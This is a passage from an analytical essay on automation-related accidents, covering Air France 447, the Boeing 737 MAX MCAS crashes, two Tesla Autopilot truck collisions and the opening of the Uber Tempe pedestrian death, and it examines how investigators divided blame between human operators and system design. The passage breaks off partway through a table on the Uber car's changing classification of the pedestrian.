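In 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Elish reconstructs the sequence from the official investigation and a journalist's account. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls then changed from "normal law", in which computers override any command that would stall the plane, to "alternate law", which has no such protection. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, probably in panic, and the plane went into a stall, which pilots correct by lowering the nose.

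The cockpit made the stall harder to recognise. One pilot pushed his control stick forward while the other pulled back, and neither could feel the other's inputs. The wings eventually met the air at such an extreme angle that the computer rejected the angle reading and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

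The French investigation agency, the BEA, reported in 2012 that the frozen tubes had set off the accident and that the crew's responses had ultimately caused the crash. It also cited system feedback, communication and training. American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN reported that they "did not know how to react" and mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known of the icing problem and had already begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane. The coverage differed from the BEA's report mostly in emphasis, since CNN's phrase about the crew losing "cognitive control" came from the BEA.

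Elish argues that the pilots became a moral crumple zone. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated Airbuses, and the crew had to take over when the automation could no longer cope. The pilots' actions did matter, because the aircraft was still flyable, and was above 30,000 feet more than a minute after the controls changed law. Elish concedes that they had enough information, and that they should have had the knowledge and time to recover. "Pilot error" was therefore an accurate label, but an incomplete one. Better training in stalls and manual flying is a reasonable response to the crash, but it would not fix a warning that stops when a stall gets worse and resumes when the pilot begins to correct it.

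Mode confusion may not describe this accident precisely. It would if the pilot pulled back because he thought the stall protection was still active, but Elish suggests that he panicked instead. The broader 1996 finding, that crews too often could not tell what the automation was doing, fits much better. The FAA's 2006 rule came too late for the A330, one of the types the 1996 team had reviewed.

By then, regulators and industry had returned to the subject. Flight Safety Foundation (2006) reported the launch of a study to update the 1996 review and take account of a decade of improvements in cockpit design and training. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) published the resulting report, with 29 findings and 18 more recommendations. By the time of the Asiana crash in 2013, investigators could use the label "mode confusion" to attribute an accident to the design as well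 as the pilot. Boeing's 737 MAX later showed that having this label did not guarantee that a manufacturer would apply the lesson to a new system.

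## Boeing 737 MAX: a new system treated as a known malfunction

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other after software pushed their noses down in response to false sensor readings. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), had never flown on a commercial aircraft before the MAX. Boeing and the FAA nevertheless treated its failure as a "runaway stabilizer", an emergency for which 737 pilots already had a checklist.

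### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737. During early design work, Boeing found that these engines tended to lift the nose further when the plane was already at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS operated. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer for up to ten seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds after they released the switches.

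The plane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS relied on only one of them during any flight, so one faulty sensor could start the cycle and keep it going. Boeing had earlier built a version of MCAS with more protection for the KC-46, an Air Force tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the control column.

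MCAS became more powerful during development. The original MAX version, meant for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots disliked how the plane handled near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

### Why Boeing rated the failure as "major"

Manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the category for failures with a remote probability and effects such as reduced control or a heavier crew workload. Indonesian investigators, quoted by the aviation news site AirInsight, found that this rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

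Boeing relied on pilots to notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the column getting heavier, and to hold the plane level with the column or the trim switches. If the stabilizer kept moving, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabilizer, a malfunction in which the electric motor drives the stabilizer towards its limit. Under the checklist for this malfunction, pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot, cut power to the motor with two "cutout" switches and trim by hand. Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that they would react within about four seconds.

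A false angle-of-attack reading made the situation more confusing because it also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude instruments disagreed. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabilizer's movement without any of these alerts. MCAS also paused whenever a pilot used the trim switches, so the stabilizer moved less continuously than in Boeing's description of a runaway.

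In 2012, Boeing obtained evidence against its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator session in which one test pilot, with good teamwork, dealt with an unwanted activation in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and judged the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked whether Boeing should raise the hazard rating, because some pilots might not recognise the problem in time. The test took place during a tight turn, which is harder than normal flight, and one slow response doesn't show how often pilots would be slow. But the result gave Boeing a reason to test more pilots with all the alerts sounding. Boeing recorded the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and told the committee it could find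 no record of sharing them with the FAA.

Accounts differ on whether Boeing reassessed the hazard after making MCAS more powerful. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing did not rerun the safety assessments. The NTSB reports that pilots tried the change in a simulator and Boeing kept the hazard rating. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, helps reconcile these accounts. Boeing's pilots rated the hazard of the low-speed version as minor, and Boeing reused its earlier high-speed tests for the overall rating. But Boeing acknowledged to the FAA in December 2018 that it had not redone its analysis of single and multiple component failures.

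Individual Boeing engineers had raised both dangers. One asked in December 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot found the system undoing his trim, another engineer wrote that a pilot could fight it and gradually end up badly out of trim, but the engineer did not consider this a safety problem. Participants in a meeting that month concluded that no redesign was necessary.

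### A familiar name for the new system

Boeing had also described MCAS itself in familiar terms. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, presenting it as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". The participants agreed to call it MCAS internally and describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moves the stabilizer. Boeing wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. The committee accepted that the description was technically accurate, but argued that it hid how new the function was.

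On 30 March 2016, about three hours after senior managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA official agreed, unaware of the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it. Boeing says it told the FAA about the expanded operating range many times and that FAA staff observed the new version in test flights.

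### The flight that recovered, and its logbook

On 28 October 2018 the Lion Air plane left Denpasar for Jakarta with a replacement left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker went off at take-off and continued throughout the flight. The captain handed control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and found that his own were wrong. The first officer said the plane was too heavy to hold back, and a third pilot in the cockpit warned that it was diving. The captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim. When he turned the power back on, the plane pitched down again, so he cut it off and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

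This supports Boeing's belief that the existing procedure could work. The crew performed the runaway stabilizer checklist without having heard of MCAS, although they had a third pilot to help them.

In the maintenance log, the captain entered the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the column feels. He left out the runaway stabilizer, his use of the cutout switches, and the stick shaker, which he thought the airspeed problem had caused. KNKT attributed the omissions to his incomplete understanding of how the symptoms were related. It also called his decision to continue to Jakarta "highly unusual". In 27 comparable events on 737s since 2001, including this one, only five crews flew on to their destination.

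The engineer in Jakarta worked from the entries he had. He flushed the tubes that supply the airspeed and altitude instruments, tested the system and released the plane. The troubleshooting instructions for those faults did not require him to check the sensor's values. A separate alert, "AOA DISAGREE", would have prompted that check. Boeing had meant the alert to be standard on every MAX, but a software error disabled it on planes whose airlines had not bought an optional display, including Lion Air's. Boeing had known of the error since August 2017 and did not consider it a safety problem.

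The crew on 29 October met the same failure with no warning. The captain asked the first officer to run the unreliable airspeed checklist, which took him about four minutes to find. After the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain countered it until he handed over control. The first officer then trimmed too little, and the force on his column rose to 103 pounds. Certification rules allow 75 pounds for a brief two-handed pull.

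KNKT noted that the first officer's difficulty with checklists had appeared in training records. KNKT's contributing factors, as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, include the missing log entries and the crew's failure to manage the repeated alerts and activations.

### The known procedure, restated

On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive the next day. Both told pilots to use the runaway stabilizer checklist, and the directive also told them to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Neither document mentioned MCAS. The FAA later explained that it had deleted the name from its draft because an unfamiliar term could confuse pilots in an emergency.

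Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She told the committee that the directive gave pilots a long list of symptoms that did not identify the failure and differed considerably from those of a runaway stabilizer. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November after many of them asked for information.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said that Boeing began redesigning the software immediately after the first crash. But labeling the failure a known malfunction made it seem acceptable to keep flying the plane in the meantime. When American Airlines pilots objected that a single sensor could cause MCAS to fail, a Boeing official replied that the trained pilot was part of the system.

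On 3 December the FAA estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unfixed. It assumed that one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly, even with the directive in force, and projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 planes. The House committee expressed this as a crash every two years, but only 240 to 390 planes were in service that winter. If each plane served for 30 years, the estimate would mean about one crash per 10,000 years of aircraft service, so the chance of another crash before July 2019, when the FAA expected a fix, would have been roughly 2%.

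Those numbers make waiting look defensible, but they depended on the one-in-100 assumption. By then two crews had faced the failure, and one had crashed. The directive should have improved the odds, though nobody had measured by how much.

Boeing maintained its position on training too. In January 2019 it wrote to the FAA that MCAS did not affect the knowledge or skills pilots needed, and proposed that training on the revised version consist only of reading. The FAA doubted that this was enough and scheduled simulator tests for 13 March. Ethiopian 302 crashed on 10 March, and the FAA grounded the MAX on the day the tests were due, after every other civil aviation authority had done so.

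### Ethiopian 302

Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker and other alerts went off, as they had on the Lion Air flights. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain reversed only part of this movement and all of a second one, so the plane remained out of trim.

The crew discussed the cutout switches and used them. This was the central step of the directive's procedure, but it left the stabilizer nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard on their columns. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim commands, which meant the switches were on again. MCAS activated five seconds later and the plane dived.

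The crash provides evidence for both sides of the argument about the pilots. They recognised the failure and began the checklist, so it seems wrong to say they simply did not know what to do. But they did not first restore the trim, and they apparently restored power to the motor against the directive. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the failure and correct it in time, but had not tested how crews would manage either amid so many alerts.

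### Pilot skill, airline standards and the replies

Early accounts of the Lion Air crash focused on the airline. One month after the crash, The Jakarta Post (2018) reported, based on KNKT's preliminary findings, that the plane had been unfit to fly. Boeing responded to the same findings with a detailed list of the airline's maintenance actions. Arab News noted that Boeing also pointed to the existing stabilizer drill and did not mention the new system. The aviation site Code7700 first describes the crash as apparently a simple runaway trim that the crew could easily have countered, then explains why it was less simple.

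The journalist and former pilot William Langewiesche made the best-known argument about pilot skill in the *New York Times Magazine* in September 2019. He attributed both crashes mainly to poor basic flying ability, and blamed rapid airline growth and weak training as well as Boeing's misplaced confidence in pilots. KNKT's findings on the first officer and the log give some support to his first point. Even so, a designer who sells aircraft worldwide has to plan for the pilots who will fly them. KNKT likewise recommended a design suited to "a larger population of flight-rated pilots", according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

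Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, had defended the pilots in testimony to Congress in June. He said from experience that the shock of a sudden emergency makes it harder for a pilot to analyse it, and he traced the accidents to design decisions made years earlier. The committee cited a dissertation that found pilots needed 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after being startled. Boeing had acknowledged by the time of the committee's report that its assumptions about response times were wrong, according to CBS News.

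### What four inquiries said about the classification

KNKT's list of contributing factors, as reproduced by Aviation Safety Network, begins with the assumptions about pilots, which followed industry guidelines but proved incorrect. The list also includes MCAS's dependence on one sensor, the poor documentation for pilots, the missing alert, the faulty replacement sensor and the crew's performance. KNKT thus treated the label as a design error but did not clear the airline.

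The NTSB addressed the method behind the label. In September 2019 it concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, which fall into three groups:

- Boeing should reassess the MAX with every possible alert included and change the design, procedures or training where needed. Other manufacturers should do the same for their airliners, and the FAA should inform foreign regulators.
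- The FAA should develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses, then write them into its rules and guidance.
- The FAA should set standards for cockpit systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action, and then require such systems.

Much of this was already known. The NTSB cited the FAA's own 1996 review of cockpit automation, which had warned that secondary alerts could hide the main failure. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had found no satisfactory way to assess human error in a particular design. The aviation industry had recorded and explained the general lesson, but the certification process still let a manufacturer assume that pilots would respond correctly. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in an NTSB announcement that the recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions.

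In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of aviation regulators from several countries, reported on the certification of the MAX. The House committee quotes the review's findings at length. The review found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and respond to failures. It also found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments spread across separate groups. The reviewers believed that the FAA's technical staff would have required a formal paper on this new use of the stabilizer if they had known the details. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 such papers for the MAX, none of them about MCAS.

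The committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, was the harshest. It accused Boeing of deliberately playing down MCAS and concluded that the FAA should have treated MCAS as a safety-critical system. It also noted that Boeing and the FAA had each reviewed the certification after the first crash and found no violation of the rules. If they were right, the rules needed changing, since a plane that complied with them had crashed twice.

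### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

In their final report, published in December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to repeated MCAS commands caused by false sensor readings. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but objected that the investigators had said too little about the crew. In separately published comments, it argued that the pilots could have recovered the plane by following the procedures available at the time. France's BEA, which had read the plane's flight recorders, also thought that the crew's actions and poor coordination had contributed, particularly before MCAS first activated.

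The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault dating from the plane's manufacture, while the NTSB thought something, probably a bird, had struck the sensor.

The NTSB's comments are consistent with its 2019 recommendations, because a crew may be able to recover from a failure even if designers should never have expected crews to do so as reliably as they did. Ethiopia's report risked leaving out lessons about training and workload, just as the earlier emphasis on pilots had left out lessons about design. The NTSB also wanted more analysis of how the crew had experienced the alerts, which would have helped with both kinds of lessons.

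### What reached the rules

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once per event, and pilots can always overpower it with the column. The FAA also required simulator training, a requirement Boeing had designed the programme to avoid.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directed the FAA to require manufacturers to assess significant design changes using realistic pilot response times, and update the assessment when the design changes again. Manufacturers must also disclose systems that can alter a plane's flight path without a pilot's command. Both requirements address problems that occurred with MCAS.

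The Act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system that helps crews decide what to do first. Two more versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, were still awaiting approval then. Congress exempted them and instead required additional safety features across the MAX fleet, including a way to silence false stall warnings. At the end of 2025 the FAA had not certified either version.

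A broader revision of the FAA's system safety rules took effect in September 2024. It deals mainly with hidden faults that leave a plane one failure away from disaster, an issue advisers had raised long before the MAX. The rule does not specify a pilot reaction time.

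## Two Teslas under trucks: Williston 2016 and Delray Beach 2019

In 2016 and again in 2019, a Tesla drove under the trailer of a truck that was crossing a Florida highway, and the driver died. Both cars were using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that Tesla introduced in October 2015. Autopilot combines a cruise control that slows for traffic ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it. Anyone who buys a car with driver assistance can switch it on the same day, without the kind of training airline pilots get before they fly a new type of airliner.

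### What the car recorded at Williston

Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old Tesla enthusiast, was driving a Model S east on US Highway 27A near Williston on the afternoon of 7 May 2016. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The Tesla hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone, and the impact tore off the car's roof.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the trip from the car's data. Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes, during which the car detected Brown's hands on the steering wheel seven times, for 25 seconds in total, and once went almost six minutes without detecting them. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and sounded a chime six times, and he always responded before the second, louder chime. His last action, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, was to raise the cruising speed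 to 74 mph. Neither he nor the car braked. The day was clear and the road straight, and the NTSB calculated that he and the truck driver could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds.

### Driver, truck or design

The Florida Highway Patrol cited the truck driver for a noncriminal traffic violation. Tesla announced the crash on 30 June, nearly eight weeks after it happened. According to Stilgoe, the company called the circumstances exceptional, described Autopilot as in "a public beta phase", and said the driver alone was responsible for driving safely. The car displayed a reminder to keep both hands on the wheel whenever a driver switched on Autosteer.

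NHTSA investigated whether the cars had a defect and closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding one. Its closing report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), deals with the automatic emergency brakes and Autopilot separately. Carmakers had developed emergency brakes to prevent rear-end collisions. An agency-sponsored project had found in 2011 that they could not respond reliably to crossing traffic, and none of the dozen carmakers the agency surveyed in 2016 had designed theirs to do so. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing target. The agency concluded that Tesla's brakes had worked as designed.

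The question about Autopilot was harder, because under US case law a risk from reasonably foreseeable misuse may count as a defect. NHTSA called distractions of more than seven seconds, such as Brown's appeared to be, "uncommon, but foreseeable". It found that Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention or fell asleep, and judged that the company's safeguards had dealt with the unreasonable part of the risk. A software update in September 2016 had also strengthened those safeguards, so that drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for the rest of the trip. NHTSA advised drivers to read their manuals, but acknowledged in a footnote that people do not always do this and that manufacturers must therefore design "with the inattentive driver in mind".

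In September 2017 the NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance warned against. According to the manual, Autosteer was for highways with entry and exit ramps, but US-27A has junctions and driveways. Tesla's software could identify the type of road and used this to set a maximum speed, which was 90 mph on US-27A, but not to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. The Board also found that measuring force on the steering wheel was a poor way to judge attention, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

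Christopher Hart, a member of the Board and a pilot, added that aviation had learned from experience not to automate tasks just "because we can". He also thought that the name "Autopilot" might mislead the public, who, unlike airline pilots, may not know how much work an autopilot leaves to the pilot. Later accounts left out some of these findings. The trucking magazine Overdrive wrote in *NTSB* (2017) that the Tesla driver was "mostly to blame", a judgement the Board had not made.

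The familiar labels were partly right. The truck driver should have yielded, an attentive driver would have had time to brake, and no emergency braking system then on the market would reliably have stopped the car. NHTSA and the NTSB both considered driver inattention foreseeable, and they disagreed mainly about whether Tesla had done enough about it. Because NHTSA accepted that the system had "worked as designed," it treated the crash as a familiar kind of accident, to be remedied by a more attentive driver. Tesla's update did change the design somewhat, but the company decided how.

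### The claim that crashes fell by 40%

NHTSA's closing report also compared how often airbags had deployed per mile before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, and found a drop of almost 40%. Bloomberg's headline that day was "Tesla's Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes". The finding drew broad attention as an apparent endorsement from the government's safety regulator (Claims Journal, 2019). According to a footnote in the report, the rates covered all miles driven after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on.

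Tesla cited the figure again after another driver died using Autopilot in March 2018. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that NHTSA then said it had made only a "cursory comparison" and "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology".

Randy Whitfield, who runs the Maryland statistics company Quality Control Systems Corp., had requested the underlying data in February 2017. NHTSA refused, arguing that disclosure would probably harm Tesla's competitive position. He sued, and received the data 641 days after his request. He published his analysis as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

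NHTSA had counted 86 airbag deployments in about 65 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in about 236 million miles afterwards, or 1.33 and 0.81 per million miles. But for many cars, Tesla had supplied only the last odometer reading before the installation and the first one after it, and NHTSA left out the miles in between. If a car had driven 500 miles at the first reading and 3,000 at the second, NHTSA would have counted 500 miles without Autosteer and ignored the next 2,500, although the car had driven some of those without it too. These omissions inflated both crash rates, but the earlier one much more.

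Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had an exact mileage from before the installation. Their crash rate rose by 59% after it, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Tesla replied that the analysis had discarded all the other cars, according to Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*. This is a fair objection to the 59% figure, because the 5,714 cars may not be typical. Whitfield's statistical model also produced the strange result that cars became less likely to have an airbag crash the further they drove, and he qualified the increase with "if these data are to be believed". But Tesla's objection does not justify the 40% figure, which depended on the missing miles.

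An insurance industry study cited in Whitfield's report found 13% fewer collision claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled, and no significant change in claims for injury or damage to other people's property. This benefit is smaller than NHTSA's figure implied. Neither NHTSA nor Whitfield could compare miles driven on Autopilot with miles driven by hand. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that NHTSA require carmakers to report both crashes and miles driven with such systems on.

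### A missed truck and a missing explanation

Tesla gave the NTSB data from the 42 hours before the crash, with 53 types of measurement, including speed, steering angle, pedal positions and the state of the automation, and 42 types of error message. Nothing in the data indicated that the car had identified the truck. The camera had saved some images, but of an unrelated event. An NTSB staff member, quoted by Stilgoe, told the Board that the data showed the car had not detected the truck, but were "not sufficient to let us know why".

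NHTSA's engineers explained that the car's emergency brakes needed its camera and radar to agree, to avoid braking for false alarms. The camera system was trained on pictures of vehicles' rear ends, so it would not have treated the side of a trailer as a target. The radar targeted vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. This makes it unsurprising that the car did not brake for the truck, but it does not establish which sensor or software step failed that day.

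At Strasbourg, investigators worked out the autopilot's unrecorded mode from the way the plane moved. That method could not work at Williston, because the car would have driven on in the same way whether the camera missed the trailer, the radar ignored it or the software discarded what the sensors detected.

Without an explanation, other carmakers could not tell whether their own systems had the same weakness, and regulators could not check whether Tesla's changes had removed it. The data also made it easier to reach findings about the driver, because they showed how many seconds his hands were on the wheel but not how the software had interpreted the scene ahead. Investigators could read the data only with Tesla's proprietary software, so they relied on the company to retrieve and interpret them. Tesla cooperated, and one of its engineers, a former crash investigator, joined the NTSB's team.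 The Board recommended that the Department of Transportation define the data needed to understand such crashes, and that NHTSA make sure new cars record them in a form that investigators can obtain.

### What people learned, according to Stilgoe

Stilgoe finds that Tesla learned something from the crash but avoided publicly linking it to flaws in its cars. The September 2016 update relied more on radar, which is better than a camera at picking out a white truck against a white sky. It also shortened the time drivers could go without touching the wheel. Above 45 mph, the first warning now came after two minutes, or three if the car was following another vehicle, instead of after one to five minutes. Tesla also dropped a claim, made for an early version of the update, that Autosteer could navigate highway interchanges.

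Stilgoe is more critical of NHTSA. The agency broke Autopilot into familiar components and assessed each as a small improvement on earlier technology, but it overlooked larger questions about how people would use the whole system. It also assumed an unrealistically tidy world in which drivers read manuals and follow them. Stilgoe thinks the agency might have framed the case very differently if the crash had killed a pedestrian or another driver.

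Tesla attributed the problem to drivers and critics. The director of its Autopilot programme wrote that human complacency called for education, monitoring and enforcement, "not dumbed down safety systems". When the editor of *Fortune* argued that Tesla should have disclosed the crash to investors, Elon Musk told him to "do the bloody math", claiming that Autopilot could save half a million lives a year if every car had it. Stilgoe objects that people care about control, fairness and new kinds of failure as well as average safety. Musk's argument would still matter if the numbers supported it, but the best-known official figure in its favour was the 40% that NHTSA later disowned.

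In *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Stilgoe writes that it took the NTSB to appreciate the novelty and importance of the crash. The novelty was limited to untrained members of the public facing two known problems at 74 mph. The difficulty of supervising automation was familiar from aviation, and carmakers already knew that their emergency brakes could not handle crossing traffic.

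### Delray Beach

The NTSB recommended that Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo restrict driver assistance to the conditions it was designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. Better methods already existed. Cadillac's Super Cruise, for example, used a small infrared camera to track the driver's head position. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers had restricted their systems.

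NHTSA (2018) answered the NTSB in February of that year. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said at a public meeting in February 2020 that five of the six carmakers had responded and Tesla had not.

The second crash happened in Delray Beach at 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019. A Model 3 was travelling south on US Highway 441 at 69 mph when a truck leaving a farm's driveway slowed at the stop sign without stopping and began to cross the highway at about 11 mph. The car went under the trailer, lost its roof and coasted for about 1,680 feet. Heavy Duty Trucking reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings that Autopilot was on. The findings also indicated that the driver, who was 50, had engaged it about 10 seconds before the collision, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel for just under eight seconds.

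The table compares the Williston findings with those in the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 74 mph | 69 mph |
| Time on Autopilot | 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip | About 10 seconds before impact |
| Driver's reaction to the truck | None | None |
| Probable cause | Truck driver's failure to yield; car driver's inattention due to overreliance | The same |
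| Role of Tesla's design | Contributed to the driver's overreliance | Contributed to the crash, as did Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use the system |
| Role of NHTSA | None stated | Contributed, by not developing a way to check carmakers' safeguards |

Tesla's main change after Williston was to make the warnings come earlier. This could not have helped at Delray Beach, because the warnings still took minutes to come and the driver looked away for eight seconds. The NTSB's first recommendation would have kept Autopilot off there, since driveways opened onto the highway. A distracted driver might still have hit the truck without Autopilot. But the same kind of crash had happened on a type of road the Board had warned about, and this time the Board counted the regulator's inaction among the causes.

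That June, NHTSA (2020) wrote to the NTSB that it was still researching driver-monitoring systems and would consider action once the research was complete. It asked the Board to classify its response as acceptable.

### From isolated events to a recall

NHTSA had looked at other Autopilot crashes in its first inquiry. Some involved mode confusion, for instance after drivers accidentally overrode Autosteer. In 2017 the agency described these as "isolated events" with different contributing factors, and saw no pattern that suggested a defect.

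In 2021 it opened a new investigation, which it upgraded in June 2022 to examine how Autopilot might undermine a driver's supervision. This time the investigators grouped the crashes. They analysed 956 that Tesla, drivers, the media and others had reported by 30 August 2023. They set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the remaining 467 formed three groups:

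- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard. Williston fits this description.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer inadvertently.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, such as rain.

The second group closely resembles the accidental overrides that the agency had considered isolated in 2017. At least 13 of the 467 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on drivers with a system that encouraged drivers to be confident in it. This left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the car could do, and led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". The legal idea of foreseeable misuse had also been central in 2017, when the agency thought Tesla had dealt with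 it.

More evidence helps to explain the reversal. NHTSA had learned of most of the 467 crashes from media reports or through a standing order that requires manufacturers to report crashes involving Level 2 systems. The investigators also tested rival systems and consulted human factors specialists. But a list of crashes does not include the miles driven safely, so it cannot show whether Teslas on Autopilot crash more or less often than other cars. It is better evidence of how the crashes happen.

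On 12 December 2023, after several discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, covering every model it had built with Autopilot. The remedy was meant to make the warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion. NHTSA's summary of the remedy does not include restricting Autopilot to suitable roads. The NTSB had explained the problem to Tesla and made recommendations in September 2017. The formal remedy came more than six years later and covered only part of them.

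NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and at the same time opened a recall query, RQ24009, to assess whether the remedy worked. Its 2026 inquiries into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, are separate.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the question with Tesla's own safety statistics. In a letter, the office of Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, notes that NHTSA's order covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and that Tesla counts differently. The difference matters when a driver takes over moments before a collision because the automation has done something dangerous. Markey's office also notes that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it to Tesla.

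## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental automated driving system, which it hoped to bring to Level 4. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. Unlike the Tesla drivers in Florida, who were customers, Vasquez worked for the company that had built the system, planned the route and trained her, so only Uber needed to learn any lessons about these.

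### How the label kept changing

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that kind of object. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. When the software changed an object's label, it discarded the earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were.

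The table follows the data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
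| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
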